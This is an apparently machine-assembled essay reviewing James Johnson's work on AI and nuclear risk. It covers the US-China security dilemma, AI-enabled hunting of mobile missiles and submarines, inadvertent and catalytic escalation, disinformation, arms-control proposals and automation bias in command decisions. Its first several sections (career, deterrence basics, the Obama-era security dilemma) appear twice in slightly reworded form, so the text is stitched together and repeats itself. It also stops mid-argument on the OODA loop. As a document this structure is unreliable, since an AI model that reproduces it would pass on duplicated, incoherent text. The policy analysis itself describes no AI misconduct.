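# James Johnson on AI, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

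## Johnson's career and his early work on the United States and China

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland who writes about nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that AI makes nuclear war by mistake more likely, even if no government gives a machine the power to launch. He thinks the danger starts well before anyone gives an order, because software may expose an enemy's hidden missiles or lead a frightened leader to misjudge what the other side is doing.

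Johnson came to the subject through China. Before entering academia he worked in finance, mostly in China, and he speaks fluent Mandarin, according to the biography in NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), the record of a talk he gave to a Pentagon research programme. He took his doctorate at the University of Leicester and stayed on as a research fellow. He then held a fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, and later a post at Dublin City University. He is now senior lecturer and director of strategic studies at Aberdeen and a visiting scholar at the Belfer Center, Harvard's institute for science and international affairs.

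According to his University of Aberdeen profile, the bodies Johnson advises include the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and an international commission on responsible military AI. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in catastrophic risks, funds his current project on decision-support systems. This software analyses information and suggests assessments or actions to a human, who makes the decision. His forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, is also about these systems. He published books on AI and nuclear risk in 2021 and 2023, and one on military command in 2024.

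### How deterrence works, and how it fails

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that they would lose too much by it. Its success depends on what the attacker believes, which is why Johnson, in the talk that NSI recorded, said deterrence requires understanding the other side's interests, aims and perceptions.

Two rivals, North and South, might each have a hundred nuclear missiles on trucks that move about in forests. If North could find and destroy only perhaps twenty of South's, the remaining eighty could still ruin North's cities, so North's leaders would have no reason to attack. Strategists call South's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Strategic stability exists when both sides have this capability and neither has much reason to strike first or to race for new arms. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic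 Deterrence* (2023) found that Chinese military writers usually define strategic stability much as Western ones do. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability in which neither side feels pressed during a crisis to strike before it is struck.

Now suppose North's leaders, afraid of a surprise attack, buy better satellites and software that can pick out trucks in the images. They only want earlier warning, but the same images could be used for counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them rather than on its cities. South's generals recalculate and find that North might destroy ninety-five missiles and shoot down the rest in flight. So they scatter the trucks and put the crews on alert. North's analysts see trucks leaving their bases and conclude that South is preparing to attack.

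This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Nobody wanted a war, but both countries are now less safe. In a crisis, South's leaders may feel they must fire their missiles before they lose them.

Another weak point is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders receive warning and give orders. An attack that cut those links could leave all hundred missiles intact with nobody able to order their launch. A satellite that stops working in a crisis can therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack, whatever the real cause.

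### The security dilemma under Obama

Johnson builds his first book, *The US-China Military & Defense Relationship during the Obama Presidency* (2018), around this idea. In late 2011 the Obama administration announced a "pivot" to Asia. It sent marines to Australia and planned to raise the share of US naval forces in the region from 50 to 60 per cent. Many of these policies continued those of the Bush years. The administration wanted to deter China and reassure American allies, but Johnson argues that the pivot encouraged Chinese leaders to act more assertively and so damaged the security it was meant to protect.

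To explain this, Johnson draws on three theorists. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Herbert Butterfield added that a leader who knows his own intentions are peaceful finds it hard to grasp that his rival cannot see them. Robert Jervis then argued that the dilemma varies in severity and is worst where attack is easier and cheaper than defence and where nobody can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one.

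Johnson uses their work to build a test with three conditions: there is no authority above the states; the states are accumulating power, including arms that could be used to attack; and neither has aggressive designs on the other. If one does, its rival's fear is correct and there is no dilemma.

The third condition matters most and is the hardest to establish. Johnson concedes that leaders cannot know one another's intentions, yet he concludes that his evidence confirms a genuine security dilemma between the United States and China. I think it supports a narrower conclusion. He documents mistrust, arms racing and worst-case planning, which a security dilemma would produce, but so would a contest with a China that really did intend to drive the Americans out.

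## Johnson's career and his early work on the United States and China

James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland, writes about nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that AI makes nuclear war by mistake more likely, even if no government ever lets a machine launch nuclear weapons. He argues that well before anyone orders a launch, software may expose an enemy's hidden missiles or lead a frightened leader to misjudge what the other side is doing.

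Before entering academia, Johnson worked in finance, mostly in China, and he speaks fluent Mandarin, according to the biography in NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), the record of a talk he gave to a Pentagon research programme. He took his doctorate at the University of Leicester and stayed on as a research fellow. He then held a fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, followed by a post at Dublin City University. He now directs strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, where he is a senior lecturer, and is also a visiting scholar at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs.

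According to his University of Aberdeen profile, Johnson also advises the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and an international commission on responsible military AI, among others. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in catastrophic risks, funds his current project on decision-support systems, software that analyses information and suggests assessments or actions to a human decision-maker. His forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, is also about these systems. He published books on AI and nuclear risk in 2021 and 2023, and one on military command in 2024.

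### How deterrence works, and how it fails

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing potential attackers that it would bring them more harm than gain. It depends on what the attacker believes, which is why Johnson, in the talk that NSI recorded, said it requires understanding the other side's interests, aims and perceptions.

If two rivals, North and South, each had a hundred nuclear missiles on trucks that move about in forests, North could find and destroy perhaps twenty of South's. The remaining eighty would be enough to ruin North's cities, so North's leaders would have no reason to attack. South would have a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategic stability exists when both sides have this capability and neither has much reason to strike first or to race for new arms. Chinese military writers usually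 define the term much as Western ones do, according to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023). Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability in which neither side feels pressed, during a crisis, to strike before the other does.

Suppose North's leaders fear a surprise attack and, wanting only earlier warning, buy better satellites and software that can pick out trucks in the images. The same images could also be used for counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them rather than on its cities. South's generals recalculate and find that North might destroy ninety-five missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest in flight, so they scatter the trucks and put the crews on alert. North's analysts see trucks leaving their bases and conclude that South is preparing to attack.

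This is the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to defend itself and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. Nobody in the example wanted a war, but both countries are now less safe. In a crisis, South's leaders may feel they must use their missiles or lose them.

Another weak point is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders receive warning and give orders. An attack that cut those links could leave all hundred missiles intact with nobody able to order their launch. A satellite that stops working in a crisis can therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack, whatever the cause.

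### The security dilemma under Obama

Johnson built his first book, *The US-China Military & Defense Relationship during the Obama Presidency* (2018), around this idea. In late 2011 the Obama administration announced a "pivot" to Asia. It sent marines to Australia and planned to raise the share of US naval forces in the region from 50 to 60 per cent. The pivot was meant to deter China and reassure American allies, but Johnson argues that it encouraged Chinese leaders to act more assertively, which made cooperation harder and arguably hurt American interests in the region.

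To explain this, he draws on three theorists. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Herbert Butterfield added that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful find it hard to grasp that their rivals cannot see those intentions. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is most severe where attack is easier and cheaper than defence and where nobody can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one.

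Johnson combines their work into a test with three conditions. There must be no authority above the states. The states must be accumulating power, including arms they could use to attack. Neither state may have aggressive designs on the other, because if one does, its rival is right to fear it and there is no dilemma.

The third condition matters most and is the hardest to establish. Johnson concedes that leaders cannot know one another's intentions, yet he concludes that a genuine security dilemma existed between the United States and China. His evidence shows only mistrust, arms racing and worst-case planning. A security dilemma would produce all of these, but so would a contest with a China that really did intend to drive the Americans out.

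### What American analysts misread

Johnson is more convincing on how American analysts reasoned. They worried most about "anti-access/area denial" (A2/AD), the use of missiles, submarines, cyberattacks and other means to keep an outside military away from a region or hamper it once it arrives. In *Washington's Perceptions and Misperceptions of Beijing's Anti-access Area-denial (A2-AD) 'Strategy'*, he asks how the Americans came to think that China intends to exclude US forces from the Western Pacific, and sets aside whether it does.

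Johnson argues that the analysts started with a list of what an A2/AD campaign would require and found Chinese weapons that fitted it. They then took the weapons as proof of a coherent strategy aimed mainly at the United States, and used Chinese texts to fill the gaps. Yet the term A2/AD seldom appears in official Chinese military sources. Johnson also finds few signs of a mature doctrine in China's purchases, training and peacetime signalling. For instance, Chinese commanders had rarely used submarines to send warnings, with the possible exception of 2006, when one surfaced near the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. He considers many of the analysts' conclusions about China reasonable, but objects to inferring its intentions from a list of weapons.

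Johnson acknowledges that Chinese doctrine made the analysts' job harder. Its core principle, "active defence", commits China to strike only after the enemy has struck. But *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, distinguishes a political first shot from a tactical one. It treats a violation of China's sovereignty as a political first shot, after which Chinese forces may fire the first tactical one. The text does not specify what would count as a violation. Pentagon planners could therefore hardly rule out a surprise attack, and they responded with Air-Sea Battle, an offensive concept for defeating A2/AD. Johnson thinks the concept implicitly cast China as a power intent on overturning the regional order, and so gave Chinese leaders a reason to arm further.

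Official American opinion has not since moved closer to Johnson's view. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024) describes heavy Chinese investment in the means to attack US forces and bases, and calls the threat increasingly acute.

### Nuclear "war-fighting"

On nuclear weapons, by contrast, Johnson thinks outsiders had been too relaxed. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a small force, and most foreign analysts assumed that it stored the warheads apart from the missiles. Scholars called this posture minimum deterrence. In *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting*, a journal article on the same theme as a chapter of the book, Johnson argues that China had in practice already shifted towards a limited war-fighting posture.

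Johnson uses "war-fighting" to mean using nuclear weapons to deny the enemy victory, to control escalation or to force an end to a war on acceptable terms, possibly by using short-range weapons first. This is more modest than what the term often means, which is the ability to disarm an enemy in a first strike. He points to new solid-fuel, road-mobile missiles that can each carry several warheads. He also cites Zhao Xijun, a former commander in China's missile force, who called for the flexible application of deterrence across nuclear and conventional weapons. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese texts in the 1990s, had concluded that Chinese strategists never truly accepted minimum deterrence.

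Johnson's argument has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Only a few Chinese strategists openly advocated the change, and foreign analysts could not confirm that China had built tactical nuclear warheads. Mobile, solid-fuelled missiles would also suit a government that wanted only a survivable second-strike force. Inferring a new purpose from them resembles the reasoning he criticises in the Pentagon's analysts, although he relies much more on Chinese texts than they did.

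The chapter also describes a risk that does not depend on Chinese intentions. China was fielding missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and evidence suggested that its nuclear and conventional forces shared command structures. An American strike on conventional missiles might therefore look to Chinese leaders like the start of an attack on their nuclear deterrent. Johnson adds that the risk would grow if China adopted launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. In *China's Evolving Approach to Nuclear War-Fighting* (2017), a short piece for The Diplomat, he predicted that American leaders would see such a change as a fundamental challenge to the military balance.

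### The networked battlefield and the turn to AI

After watching American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, Chinese planners set out to link sensors, computers, commanders and weapons into one network, which would supply the targeting information that missiles need. They call this programme "informatization". Johnson argues that the network worried the Americans more than any single weapon did, because it made all of the weapons more effective.

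It also gave both sides a reason to shoot first. Chinese analysts regarded an enemy's network as one of the easiest targets on a modern battlefield, and they assumed that the United States would attack theirs at the start of a war. Whichever side disabled the other's network first would have the advantage. Satellites made matters worse because the same ones serve civilians and soldiers. American planners could not rule out that China's Beidou navigation satellites would guide missiles, and Chinese planners could not rule out that American missile defences would shoot down satellites.

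It was unclear how close China was to such a network. The US Office of Naval Intelligence described monitoring even China's near seas, which cover some 875,000 square nautical miles, as a daunting task. The Philippine Sea, which would matter in a war over Taiwan, adds another 1.5 million. The Pentagon was unsure whether China could track American carriers beyond the first island chain, the line of islands nearest its coast.

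AI is a minor topic in the 2018 book. Johnson mentions a Chinese institute for military robotics and AI, founded in late 2016, and counts AI among the technologies with both civilian and military uses that make a rival's intentions harder to read. Within a year it had become his main subject. In *Artificial intelligence and future warfare*, Johnson (2019) tried to replace loose speculation with a survey of the specific innovations likely to matter to armed forces, from the battlefield to grand strategy. He warned that the rapid spread of AI, if unchecked, could become a major source of instability and great-power rivalry. He also called its likely influence on military power "deterministic", which fits poorly with his view that governments could still check it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists his later work at Monterey on drone swarms, cyberattacks and nuclear warfare.

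His second article of that year, *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?* (2019), extended the argument about A2/AD to AI. Johnson held that the United States had a first-mover advantage in military AI, and that competition would probably narrow the gap with China. He focused on American fears that China would take this advantage away, and called it "unassailable" while describing them. He expected these fears to lead US officials to treat even small Chinese advances in AI, including those with ordinary commercial uses, as threats to national security.

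In *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies*, a later handbook chapter, Johnson described how a Chinese state-run investor obtained software from the AI company Neurala in 2017, ahead of the US Air Force. That year the Chinese government also set a goal of reaching world-leading levels in AI by 2030. American officials tightened restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei and on Chinese chipmakers, and Johnson warned that such measures could cut the ties between the two economies and deepen the security dilemma. He was also wary of the phrase "arms race", because faster competition does not prove that an arms race is under way, and planners who believe in one may adopt doctrines that bring it about.

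The United States still had the largest research and intelligence budgets, the strongest technology brands and the most advanced cyber capabilities. Johnson left open whether these would be enough to keep its lead if China caught up in AI, though he thought an international order dominated by two powers was more likely in the short to medium term than one with many.

By 2026 the Chinese military had made significant progress in linking its forces by data networks and was seeking to buy AI to automate operations and support commanders' decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of the military's published requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 in its February 2026 report *China's Military AI Wish List*.

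## How AI could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one

Johnson worries most about a conventional war between two nuclear powers in which one comes to believe that it is about to lose its means of retaliation. In this scenario, no computer launches a nuclear weapon on its own. He makes this case in two books, *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) and *AI and the Bomb* (2023), and in related articles.

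Johnson does not think AI by itself would turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article, he notes that warfare was already speeding up and armed forces were already mixing their nuclear and conventional systems. He calls AI a "force multiplier" for these trends, which would probably have continued without it.

### Hunting for hidden weapons

A government that keeps its missiles in submarines or on trucks relies on the enemy not knowing where they are. Johnson argues that AI could erode this protection. Software can search and combine far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can, and drones can carry the sensors. One cheap drone poses little threat to a modern air force, but a coordinated swarm of hundreds might look for mobile launchers, overwhelm the air defences around them, or watch the narrow waters that submarines pass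 through when leaving port.

These are conventional weapons, and a state might buy them without planning a nuclear first strike. Johnson's example is China, which has a small fleet of missile submarines. Even if American underwater drones hunted only China's attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons, Chinese commanders might fear for the missile submarines too. In *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* (2020), he warned that drone swarms could create "use-them-or-lose-them" situations.

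Cyberattacks threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems rather than the missiles. In *The AI-cyber nexus* (2019), Johnson argued that AI-aided hacking is especially risky where nuclear and conventional forces share systems, because an intruder in one force's systems may also be in the other's. In *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2020 essay for War on the Rocks, Johnson and Krabill expected NC3 systems to become more vulnerable, but acknowledged that defensive software could make a network safer by spotting unusual behaviour. Johnson is pessimistic overall because he expects competition to tempt governments into fielding AI before it is reliable.

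### Can AI find them?

Much of this depends on whether AI can find hidden forces. Johnson himself raised doubts in 2020, noting that drones' sensors might miss a submarine deep underwater, their batteries would limit their range, and the oceans are vast. But he also cited the British rear admiral John Gower, who thought that a fairly even spread of sensors might make a search of the open ocean workable.

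The best recent research supports those who doubt that AI will expose submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that detection improves only when AI is used to process passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes, and that even those gains are gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Governments are still funding the search. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese project to spread five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific.

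In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts point out that mobile missiles are hard to eliminate because the defender can use decoys, camouflage, tunnels and movement at night. The attacker can make almost no mistakes. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it would be about 37 per cent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, concludes that even a large technological lead would not give an attacker enough certainty.

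AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view, arguing that launchers are easy to destroy once located and that an attacker with working missile defences may not need to destroy them all. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's Type 094 submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones and probably not survivable, which leaves China dependent on mobile missiles. Sanchez's findings are therefore least reassuring for China, the country at the centre of Johnson's argument.

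Johnson replies that beliefs matter more than performance, since the perception that a swarm could disarm a country would be destabilising even if it were false. This is a strong reply, because a serious doubt is enough to frighten a defender, even when an attacker lacks the near-certainty of success it would need to strike. Johnson also has some evidence that such doubts exist. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how this fear could move nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert and force them to take ever more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

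But frightened governments can build more launchers or better decoys instead of shooting first. Doing so may feed an arms race, though it also makes it less urgent to fire early in a crisis. Predicting which they would choose would require good evidence about what leaders believe. Johnson conceded in 2020 that testing his submarine scenario would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking.

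### How fear leads to escalation

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes how such fears could lead to nuclear use. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes a step that it thinks is harmless but the other sees as crossing a threshold. In a 1991 book, the political scientist Barry Posen traced it to three main causes: the security dilemma, the "fog of war" and offensive military doctrine. Johnson argues that AI makes all three worse, and he adds the effects of disinformation.

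The security dilemma operates during a war as well as before it. A government that fears for its nuclear forces may respond with threats or a higher state of alert. Its rival, unaware that it provoked this response, may mistake it for unprovoked aggression, and AI leaves less time to correct the mistake.

The "fog of war", a term derived from the work of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion and uncertainty of combat. It makes a campaign harder to control and an attack harder to tell from a defensive move, and it adds to the fear of a surprise attack. Johnson thinks better sensors could add to the confusion, because people who receive more information than they can check fall back on mental shortcuts and see what they expect to see. The US Navy has already reported that its systems produce more data than it can handle.

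Posen's third cause, offensive doctrine, matters because military planners want to hit the enemy's command systems early. Johnson adds that Russia, North Korea and possibly China have moved towards doctrines that allow limited nuclear use against a stronger conventional opponent. He also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose Taiwan might therefore take bigger risks than they would to win it.

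These causes could combine in a war over Taiwan. Suppose Chinese conventional missiles are hitting American ships, and American commanders decide to cut the missile crews off from their headquarters. They hack the communications network and fire hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can change course in flight, at a command centre. The Americans see this as a conventional attack on a conventional target, but the centre and network also carry orders to China's nuclear forces.

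In Beijing, officers lose contact with some of their nuclear units, and then their sensors detect the incoming missiles. Johnson points out that people watching such a launch may not know where the missiles are heading, what they are meant to destroy or whether their warheads are nuclear. A disarming attack might begin this way, and the officers know that American software may be tracking their mobile launchers and that American missile defences could shoot down some of the missiles that survived such an attack. If they wait to find out, they may lose the ability to retaliate, so they disperse the launchers and prepare to fire. The Americans, who believe they have kept the war conventional, see China preparing for nuclear war and now have a reason to hunt the launchers in earnest.

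In this example, AI speeds up the attack and gives China more reason to fear losing its missiles. The rest of the example could have happened when Posen was writing. Johnson does not estimate how much risk AI adds.

### False alarms and false stories

Disinformation can lead the public to put pressure on its leaders. In 2018 a mistaken phone alert warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, causing confusion and disorder. Johnson suggests that North Korea could create similar panic on purpose by sending false nuclear alerts or evacuation orders, or by discrediting real ones. The Hawaii alert shows how easily such a message can frighten civilians, but it is weaker evidence of how commanders would react, because they have their own sensors to check.

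His other main case is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. After a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir, false stories and doctored pictures spread on social media during a heated Indian election campaign. According to Johnson, they inflamed public feeling and encouraged calls for retaliation, and the two countries came close to war. He does not separate the effect of the false stories from that of the attack or the election, either of which would have put pressure on the government anyway.

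Johnson worries that AI will make such material more convincing and easier to produce, and that leaders who follow public opinion on social media will be easier to manipulate. Leaders may also trap themselves by making public threats, which can deter an enemy by showing resolve but make it harder to back down. He gives the example of Donald Trump's threats in 2017, which made it harder for the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un to back down.

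### The AI-security dilemma

In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson argues that AI creates a more volatile form of the security dilemma, which he calls the "AI-security dilemma". Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, identifies three new features. Breakthroughs may come so quickly that governments would rather move first than risk being second. Peaceful commercial technology can alarm a rival as much as weapons do, because things like communication and navigation satellites provide data that could help an attacker. And market forces drive much of the development, so governments have to worry about private companies as well as other states.

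The first two are differences of degree. Fear of falling behind also drove the Cold War arms race, and satellites served both civilians and soldiers well before the recent advances in AI. The role of companies is a bigger change. The review's example is Elon Musk, who changed how his Starlink satellite network operated, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat.

### Catalytic nuclear war

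A catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two states that a third party sets off. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when strategists feared that a small nuclear power might trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. Many came to think it implausible, because a small state would face ruin if anyone discovered the plot. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), Johnson replies that terrorists may not care about being caught, and that they no longer need a bomb because they could use AI to deceive a nuclear power.

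Johnson describes one way this could happen in a short version for the Modern War Institute. During a crisis, an outside group floods social media with fake satellite images and location data that appear to show one country moving its nuclear launchers. Its rival cannot quickly tell whether they are real and, under pressure from its generals, strikes first. Johnson acknowledges that the plot could fail, since software might expose the fakes or the two governments might clear the matter up privately. But they might have little time. According to open sources he cites, operators at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of a missile attack.

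Catalytic war is distinctive because someone outside the conflict wants it to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, one of the rivals acts on purpose but misjudges how the other will see the action. An accidental war starts without a deliberate and properly informed decision to use nuclear weapons, through something like a technical fault, a human error or an unauthorised launch. Johnson classifies catalytic war inconsistently. In his article on inadvertent escalation, he treats it as a separate kind of unintentional escalation, but in his article on catalytic war, he treats it as a form of accidental war. One event can also fit several categories. For example, a false alarm created by a hacker might lead a government to launch deliberately.

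Johnson's real-world example is modest. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. The report fooled Pakistan's defence minister, who reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was false. The minister's reply was only a tweet, and the two countries were not in a military crisis.

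### Agreements between states

Most of Johnson's remedies depend on governments negotiating with each other. He favours "asymmetric" arms control, in which the two sides make different concessions instead of accepting matching limits on the same weapons. For instance, the United States might keep its underwater drones away from Chinese submarine bases if China separated its nuclear command network from its conventional one.

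He also suggests that nuclear powers could ban attacks on NC3 under international law. He admits that a ban on cyberattacks against these systems would do little to stop hackers outside government. A ban would also be hard to apply to shared systems. If a command centre directs both nuclear and conventional missiles, a ban would protect the conventional ones as well. American commanders would then have to give up an important target, and China would have a reason to keep its forces mixed.

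A third proposal is to prohibit or limit autonomous nuclear-armed missiles and the use of AI in nuclear command systems and launch decisions. In 2021 Johnson thought there was still a brief opportunity to do this, since no state had yet built AI into its systems for nuclear targeting, command or launch. That opportunity is shrinking because, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are now racing to add AI tools to nuclear command and control.

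Johnson thinks AI could also help keep the peace. Software that analyzes satellite images of missile factories and test ranges could reveal cheating on a treaty and reduce the need for inspectors at sensitive sites. Yet he also wants AI to assess suspicious military movements, and software that can do that may also be able to track mobile launchers. A country might reasonably fear that its rival would use the same images to plan an attack.

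Early warning involves a similar trade-off. AI might filter out false alarms, and it might help China, which lacks the most advanced sensors, tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. But in his 2020 article Johnson warned that detecting a missile earlier could make matters worse if nobody yet knew its target or warhead. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an earlier computer-aided warning program, VRYAN, which the Soviet Union used to estimate the risk of an American first strike. The paper links biased assessment to the 1983 scare, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

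At a 2023 seminar, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, he recommended steps that a state could largely take alone, such as better protection against cyberattacks and authentication codes for launch orders. His policy note of April 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, written for the international commission he advises, is broader. It calls for:

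- international safety standards for military AI, with humans keeping the final decision on the use of force
- arms control agreements that cover autonomous weapons and AI in command systems, and restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations
- talks and joint war games between states
- research, and training for military personnel in the limits of AI
- fictional scenarios to help leaders prepare for crises

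Johnson also wants more than one person to confirm any high-stakes military action, and he wants armed forces to test AI under extreme conditions and against deliberate attempts to fool it. The note does not explain how one government could check the software inside another's command system. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could change its code after they left, and few states would let a rival examine it. Johnson had recognised part of this problem in 2021, when he wrote that any solution would have to be as much political as technological.

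Governments have so far agreed on much less. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to human control over nuclear weapons in a joint paper on principles for responsible nuclear powers, written for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. Horowitz (2026) notes both steps. Neither commitment covers the tracking of submarines and missiles, attacks on shared command systems or disinformation. Human control would not prevent a Chinese leader from ordering a nuclear launch because a conventional strike had cut off his missile crews.

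## Why Johnson wants humans to keep command

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons leaves open how much of the thinking those humans will do. Johnson doubts that any government would knowingly let software launch its missiles. He expects officers to use software to watch the enemy, guess the enemy's intentions and draw up options. He fears that whoever gives the order will merely approve a conclusion the software has already produced.

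### When advice becomes the decision

Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines: Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (2020) that delegation is a matter of degree. Tactical tools, such as software that sorts radar data, can influence strategic decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, though armed forces like to separate the two. A president deciding whether to retaliate relies on what the warning system shows. A person or system that selects the facts and ranks the options can therefore settle a decision without having the authority to make it.

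One of his examples is RAID, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that predicts an enemy force's goals, movements and possibly emotions up to five hours ahead. In tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. Officers who had seen such results would have good reason to trust the program, and this is what worries Johnson. Psychologists have found that people distrust automated advice at first, trust it more as it proves reliable, and then keep trusting it when it is wrong. The tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles fired on friendly aircraft, and Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor.

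Keeping a human "in the loop", so that the machine cannot act without approval, does not solve the problem. People who share a task with a machine often put in less effort, as they do when they share it with other people. They may also come to see the machine as a team-mate, or as an authority to obey. None of this evidence comes from a nuclear crisis, where an officer might check a warning far more carefully than a routine alert. But studies Johnson cites in a later article found that people defer to machines more when they are stressed and short of time.

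Engineers would also have to train a warning system almost entirely on simulated attacks, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. A leader in a crisis may want to look willing to fight while leaving room to back down, and Johnson expects machines to be worse than people at reading such mixed signals. If the machines' predictions look precise anyway, they may remove the doubt that would have kept a leader cautious.

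Johnson expects authoritarian governments to automate more readily than democracies, especially if they fear a coup or doubt that their missiles would survive a first strike. This may be true of launch orders, but it is less convincing for automated advice. He notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the Pentagon to pursuing technologies such as machine learning to speed up strategic decisions.

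Johnson accepts that AI could prevent some of the mistakes tired operators make and might give leaders more time. He calls AI decision support "fundamentally destabilizing" in the article's abstract, but writes in the body that such tools are "not necessarily destabilizing". His evidence supports the weaker claim.

### Machine speed and deterrence

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare: A Perfect Storm of Instability?* (2020) is partly about how machines on opposing sides react to each other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms amplified a fall that wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Nobody can force rival armies to accept automatic halts like those a regulator can impose on traders.

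Machines may also fail differently from people, because every copy of a faulty program may make the same mistake at once and keep making it, while one officer's mistake seldom recurs in the same form. As an example of machine error, Johnson cites an image classifier that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat. The example is dated, because AI now recognises images far better, but even a rare error could be dangerous if every copy made it at once.

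A government that fears a fast enemy and doubts its second-strike capability might be tempted to automate its retaliation. The threat would deter only an enemy that knew about it, and software is hard to show. Borrowing an image from the American strategist Herman Kahn, Johnson compares such a government to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

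In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), Johnson asks whether deterrence theory still works when machines share decision-making with humans. He gives three requirements for deterrence. Both sides must be rational enough for threats to influence them. The attacker must believe the defender is able and willing to carry out the threat. The attacker must also understand the threat and trust that the defender will hold back if the attacker does.

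Deterrence relies on human fear and judgement. Software does not feel fear, so a threat can work only through the people who read its output or the goals its engineers gave it. Johnson concludes that existing theories of deterrence do not apply in the age of AI. That goes too far, since his three requirements come from those theories and are a good guide to what might go wrong. He also describes the discussion as largely speculative. It is easier to defend his more tentative conclusion that more automation and less human decision-making would probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

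### Why faster is not better

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is the American military theorist John Boyd's description of how a fighter or commander makes decisions. Many officers took it to mean that whoever completes the loop faster wins. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Johnson argues that this reading overlooks the most important step.

That step is orientation, which for Boyd meant using culture, experience and new information to make sense of what one observes. He thought it shaped the other three steps. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an incoming missile after detecting light reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the report made sense, and decided it did not.

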